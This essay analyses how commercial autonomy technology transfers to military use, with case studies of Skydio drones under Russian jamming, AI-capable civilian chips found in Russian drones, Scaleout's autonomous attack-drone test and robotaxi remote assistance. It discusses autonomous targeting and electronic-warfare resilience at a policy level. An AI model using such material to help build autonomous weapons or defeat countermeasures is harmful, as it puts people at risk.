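Software's predictions about other road users carry over to harsher use when they rest on physical limits, but are less reliable when they depend on people following traffic rules. A car travelling at 50 km/h that can slow by 6 metres per second every second needs about 16 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from a junction, it will enter the junction whatever the law requires. A driver 50 metres away could stop, and the software expects this because of the stop sign, but someone fleeing shellfire may not.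 Drivers can become less consistent about following the rules without abandoning them, though. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, presumably because most drivers still took turns.

Detailed maps probably carry over poorly to harsher use, although the evidence is indirect. Waymo's cars drove into freeway roadworks in November 2026, but an outdated map is only one possible cause. An army could make a new map by sending a crewed vehicle along the route first, but that would expose the crew to the danger that driverless trucks are meant to keep people out of.

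Remote assistance, in which a person advises the vehicle, relies on the mobile network in civilian use. That network is no help under jamming, but a military user may be able to replace the link and keep the assistance. West and colleagues describe a NATO exercise in which jamming disabled the main radio links of a unit's robotic vehicles. Technicians worked overnight to fit radios that used other frequencies and an optical link that the jammers could not affect.

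### Skydio

Skydio's first product, in 2018, was a $2,499 drone that followed people and filmed them during outdoor sports. But the Office of Naval Research and other parts of the Defense Department had largely funded the founders' earlier research at MIT, Bry told a congressional committee (*Statement of Adam Bry*, 2024).

Skydio's early drones performed badly as whole systems in Ukraine. They flew off course and got lost under Russian jamming, according to *US worried its drones failed to turn tide in Ukraine*, Ukrainska Pravda's summary of an April 2024 Wall Street Journal report. Bry called his own product "not a very successful platform on the front lines".

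Supporters of buying commercial technology can reasonably object that the drone was not an ordinary commercial one. Bennett and Vance report that the US Army's contract required the single-band radio that Russian jamming defeated. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both relied heavily on drones from DJI, which grew by selling to hobbyists and film-makers. Bry told Axios (*Skydio CEO*, 2024) that consumer drones had become the main tools for reconnaissance.

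Some evidence also supports the critics. Executives at American drone companies said they had not expected electronic warfare in Ukraine, and customers who film ski runs or inspect bridges had given them little reason to prepare for it. Bry says Ukrainian soldiers often have to modify DJI's drones to get around software that prevents take-off in the country, and that DJI's tracking technology lets Russian forces locate a pilot within seconds. Bry competes with DJI, so his account should be read with some caution.

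American drones had more success in search and rescue, scouting and war-crimes investigations, according to Fornusek's *WSJ*, another summary of the Journal's report. Bry says prosecutors used Skydio drones to investigate more than 100 sites. Some of this work takes place away from the front, and jamming is presumably weaker there than at the front. A drone that is useful in a damaged town can therefore fail at the front, a few dozen kilometres away.

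Skydio then redesigned its product. The X10D, the military version of its next model, switches frequency bands when one is jammed and uses cameras to navigate without GPS. In Ukrainian tests in March 2024, it withstood radio jamming, GPS jamming and GPS spoofing one at a time but failed when it faced several at once, Bennett and Vance report. Separate attacks are easier to withstand because they leave the drone with either its pilot or GPS. In June 2024, Bry told Congress that the X10 had passed demanding tests against high-end electronic warfare, and did not mention the failure. The company later heard that the X10D had "aced" a newer test in Ukraine.

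Its sales have improved since. The Army began giving X10Ds to soldiers in April 2025 after an urgent request, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Awards Skydio Inc. Contract for Tranche 2 Short-Range Reconnaissance Systems*. In March 2026, Skydio (2026) announced an Army order worth more than $52 million for over 2,500 of them, or roughly $21,000 each. Work on the radios continues, and Skydio has paired its drones with jam-resistant radios from the American defence company L3Harris, according to CPM Defence Network's *Skydio zeigt vernetzte Fähigkeiten auf dem Gefechtsfeld* (2026).

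These orders show that the Army trusts the drone, but no independent count of X10D missions and losses at the front appears to be public.

Skydio's navigation technology transferred well, but its first finished drone did not. The company's ability to revise its product is harder to judge. Bry says electronic warfare in Ukraine changes every few weeks. If that means every four weeks, it changed about 27 times between the invasion of February 2022 and the mixed test results of March 2024. Software updates could have dealt with some of those changes, but a drone with the wrong radio needed new hardware.

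Hsu and Kislovskiy's argument for commercial technology fits Skydio in one respect, because Bry says the company pays for almost all of its own research. Their employer, Andreessen Horowitz, was one of Skydio's first investors, so it has a direct interest in how people read this case.

### Russian drones made from civilian parts

The strongest evidence that components carry over to harsher use comes from wreckage. Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of more than 5,350 electronic parts recovered from Russian weapons. Bondar selected the drone parts that could support AI functions and sorted them by where their manufacturers are headquartered.

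| Type of part | Number identified | Share from companies based in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% |
| Memory | 122 | 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% |
| All | 705 | About 56% |

Most of the parts are commercial, with both civilian and military uses. Chinese companies account for less than 9% of them, although China is the main route by which restricted chips reach Russia. One of the more powerful parts, a small Nvidia computer from the Jetson Orin range, was found in both a Shahed and the V2U, the Russian drone without a radio link. Scaleout's Swedish test drone uses a computer from the same range. Opposing sides have therefore chosen the same civilian range for drones that must work under jamming, which leaves little doubt that the component carries over to harsher use.

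The count is a limited measure of autonomy because it includes every processor that could in theory run AI software and gives a modest chip the same weight as an Nvidia computer. Bondar says the parts alone do not prove that a drone operated autonomously. The sample also contains only drones that Ukrainians recovered.

Bondar finds that Russia has integrated AI most successfully in companies that sell to both civilian and military customers, because they have more varied data and more chances to test and retrain their models.

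Bondar's main example is ZALA Aero, which makes both the Lancet attack drone and civilian drones that inspect energy infrastructure and spot wildfires. The civilian drones use software called IRRA, which analyses video on board and marks anything unusual. A Lancet operator told an interviewer that he could switch on an AI feature called "Ira" during the final approach. Bondar infers from the similar names that the military and civilian drones share the same software. She may well be right, but the two programs could also be different despite their similar names.

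Bondar contrasts ZALA with Kronshtadt, which depends heavily on government contracts. Kronshtadt promoted drone swarms and offers a system that automates the retraining of vision models in the field, yet its Orion drone appears to work much like a conventional remote-controlled aircraft. By August 2025, industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. But Kronshtadt had also lost an investor and built up debts, and sanctions had cut off its supply of parts. Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down the Orion, a large aircraft, and better image recognition might not have prevented those losses.

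The Molniya does not fit the dual-use explanation neatly. Civilian engineers and volunteers first built it in garages for the war, and the state then paid for mass production. It had no civilian customers to supply data. Close contact with soldiers and a low price seem to explain its success. A Molniya costs about $300 in its simplest form and $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link, compared with about $50,000 for a Lancet. Even at the higher price, the 2,200 Molniyas launched in September 2025 would have cost about $11 million, while the roughly 400 Lancets launched that month would have cost $20 million. These totals do not account for how many drones hit anything.

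The Russian cases are therefore strong evidence for commercial components and weaker evidence for dual-use companies. Goldfarb and Lindsay could also point out that a Lancet attack still depends on people. In the sequence Bondar describes, a reconnaissance drone finds possible targets, staff on the ground choose one, and the Lancet receives the target's coordinates and image.

### Vehicles off the road

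Ground vehicles provide less evidence of successful transfer. Luber and Navas's example, in which a military pickup uses highway-truck software, involves a change of vehicle. Cross-country driving also removes the lane markings, traffic rules and smooth surfaces that engineers developed such software for. DARPA has a separate programme, RACER, for fast driving over rough ground, which suggests that the agency did not expect road software to be enough.

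The most useful result from an off-road trial would be the average distance a vehicle covers before a person has to intervene. If interventions are independent and equally likely on every kilometre, then:

chance of a trip without intervention = e^(−D ÷ d)

D is the total distance that all the vehicles drive, d is the average distance between interventions, and e is about 2.718. Suppose ten trucks each drive 25 kilometres, so D is 250. With one intervention every 5,000 kilometres, as might happen on a highway, the convoy has a 95% chance of arriving without help. If the trucks drive off-road and need one every 50 kilometres, the chance is below 1%, and the crew should expect about five interventions.

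These distances are invented, but they show how software that works well on a highway could still produce the "one robot, two soldiers" problem that Luber and Navas describe. A single truck in the off-road example has a 61% chance of finishing without help, so testing trucks one at a time would give much better results than testing a convoy. The formula may overstate how much help a convoy needs, because if all ten trucks meet the same ditch, one soldier may be able to find a way round for all of them.

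In their Belfer Center paper, Luber and Navas propose a "Blue Convoy" list of approved suppliers, modelled on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list of approved drones. They also want open technical standards, so that the army can replace one company's software with another's. Such standards would help with component transfer. A supplier list would speed up buying, but approval would not guarantee that a vehicle works against an enemy. Skydio's single-band drone won an Army contract in 2022 but proved easy to jam in Ukraine. A ground-vehicle list would need to include data on interventions and performance under attack for each type of terrain.

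### Scaleout's move from trucks to drones

Scaleout first developed AI for trucks and switched entirely to defence after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, which cites Ars Technica. The company mainly carried over its method of training models across many separate devices, rather than perception software for trucks. It adapted compact vision models to the weak processors in drones, tablets and field command posts.

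In January 2026, Scaleout tested its software in Sweden on ALMA, a cheap attack drone it is developing with BAE Systems Bofors. The drone reportedly located every potential threat in the test area, chose an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable target and steered its explosives there without a direct command. It followed priorities that people had set beforehand.

This is a promising result for the adapted software, but the account does not give the number of flights or false targets, or mention decoys or active jamming. It therefore shows that a civilian training method can contribute to a working military drone, but not that the drone will work against an enemy.

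The case also supports Hsu and Kislovskiy's point that separate parts of autonomous software can move between machines. Critics of that point can answer that Scaleout gave up its civilian focus to make the move. If other companies have to do the same, armed forces will save less by sharing development costs with civilian buyers.

### What robotaxi companies could learn from drone crews

Lessons from military use can also apply to civilian systems. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, argues that robotaxi companies are repeating mistakes the US military made when it began supervising drones remotely. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* summarises her five lessons on delays, controls, workload, training and emergency plans.

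She cites a remote worker who told a Waymo car to turn left because the light looked yellow on the screen, when it had already turned red. She thinks Waymo should reduce the delay by moving its assistants closer than the Philippines. The gain may be small on a good connection, because Waymo's typical delay is only a tenth of a second longer each way to centres abroad. If a person needs two seconds to understand the scene and answer, using a domestic centre shortens the exchange from 2.5 seconds to 2.3. A poor mobile connection could add a much longer delay at either location. The car can see the current light, so requiring it to check before turning would probably prevent more errors than moving the assistants.

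Confusing controls caused many early drone crashes. In one case, operators shut down the engine when they meant to launch a missile. Cummings sees a similar danger in companies that steer autonomous shuttle buses with video game controllers. This concern applies less to Waymo, whose staff normally advise the car without steering it.

Her point about workload is hard to act on because operators who supervise many drones can become overwhelmed in a crisis, but those with too little to do get bored and pay less attention. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars and 20 assistants, about four assistants were busy on a normal day. If the company hired 80 to prepare for a blackout, each would normally be busy only 5% of the time. Training other employees to help in an emergency might avoid some of that boredom, but they would need to practise often enough to be useful.

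The military changed its training once it understood which skills remote operators needed. Axios says no regulations govern robotaxi operators' qualifications, but California's 2026 rules now cover their training and qualifications.

A military drone that loses contact may have instructions to fly to a safe area or land. A robotaxi company can copy the idea of choosing such places in advance, but a car has to reach them by road, perhaps through the same traffic jam that caused the trouble. Rules for lost contact are therefore in the middle column of the table.

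The capability that carries over here is an organisation's knowledge of how people and machines fail together. Cummings's comparison is valuable because she has worked on both kinds of system, but it is still an argument from analogy. A robotaxi company could test it by giving some teams new controls, training and staffing, then comparing their errors with those of other teams in a simulated blackout.

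### The ability to revise a product

West and colleagues call a robot flexible if it can perform several roles that its designers planned, and adaptable if its users can change it between engagements in response to what they have just seen. They say software updates should ideally reach the field within 24 to 48 hours. In their example from mid-2022, Russian troops adopted new camouflage and decoys that confused Ukrainian drones, and volunteers retrained the software on fresh pictures within days.

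Machines designed for war also have this need. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team that found its carefully tuned drone was obsolete in Ukraine within three months. The team then developed optical navigation that works when jammers block every radio and satellite signal. A Ukrainian commander told DW that the HX-2, a military attack drone that uses AI to identify targets, gives his side a major advantage but, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare. He said it also cannot tell whether a target has already been destroyed, and he expected the manufacturer's staff to visit and look into other faults.

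Many technology companies release software often and can carry that habit into military work, which is a strong argument for the commercial-first approach. But a company also needs a reason to update its software for the army. DJI makes far more drones than Skydio, but Ukraine cannot direct DJI's engineers. A smaller company that depends on military orders may respond faster, even with fewer resources.

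Companies need somewhere to find their mistakes, but realistic test ranges are hard to get into. They can instead work with a partner that has wartime experience. In a Pentagon contest for attack drones at Fort Benning, Georgia, the British company Skycutter scored 99.3 with a drone it had developed with SkyFall, a Ukrainian firm. An American start-up came second with 87.5, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). The winning drone can use fibre-optic control. One contest cannot show how much of the result came from Ukrainian experience rather than a good design or skilled pilots. An army that buys the drone gets only the current design, and must keep working with both companies to get the next one.

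West and colleagues warn that soldiers who arrange quick updates with local volunteers may skip quality checks and end up with machines that no longer work together. Suppose a unit updates its drones every two days and each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one serious fault is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Checks that catch four out of five faults would reduce it to about 14%, but if they took a week, the enemy might change tactics before the update arrived. West and colleagues therefore propose a specialist army unit that could modify machines near the front under agreed technical rules.
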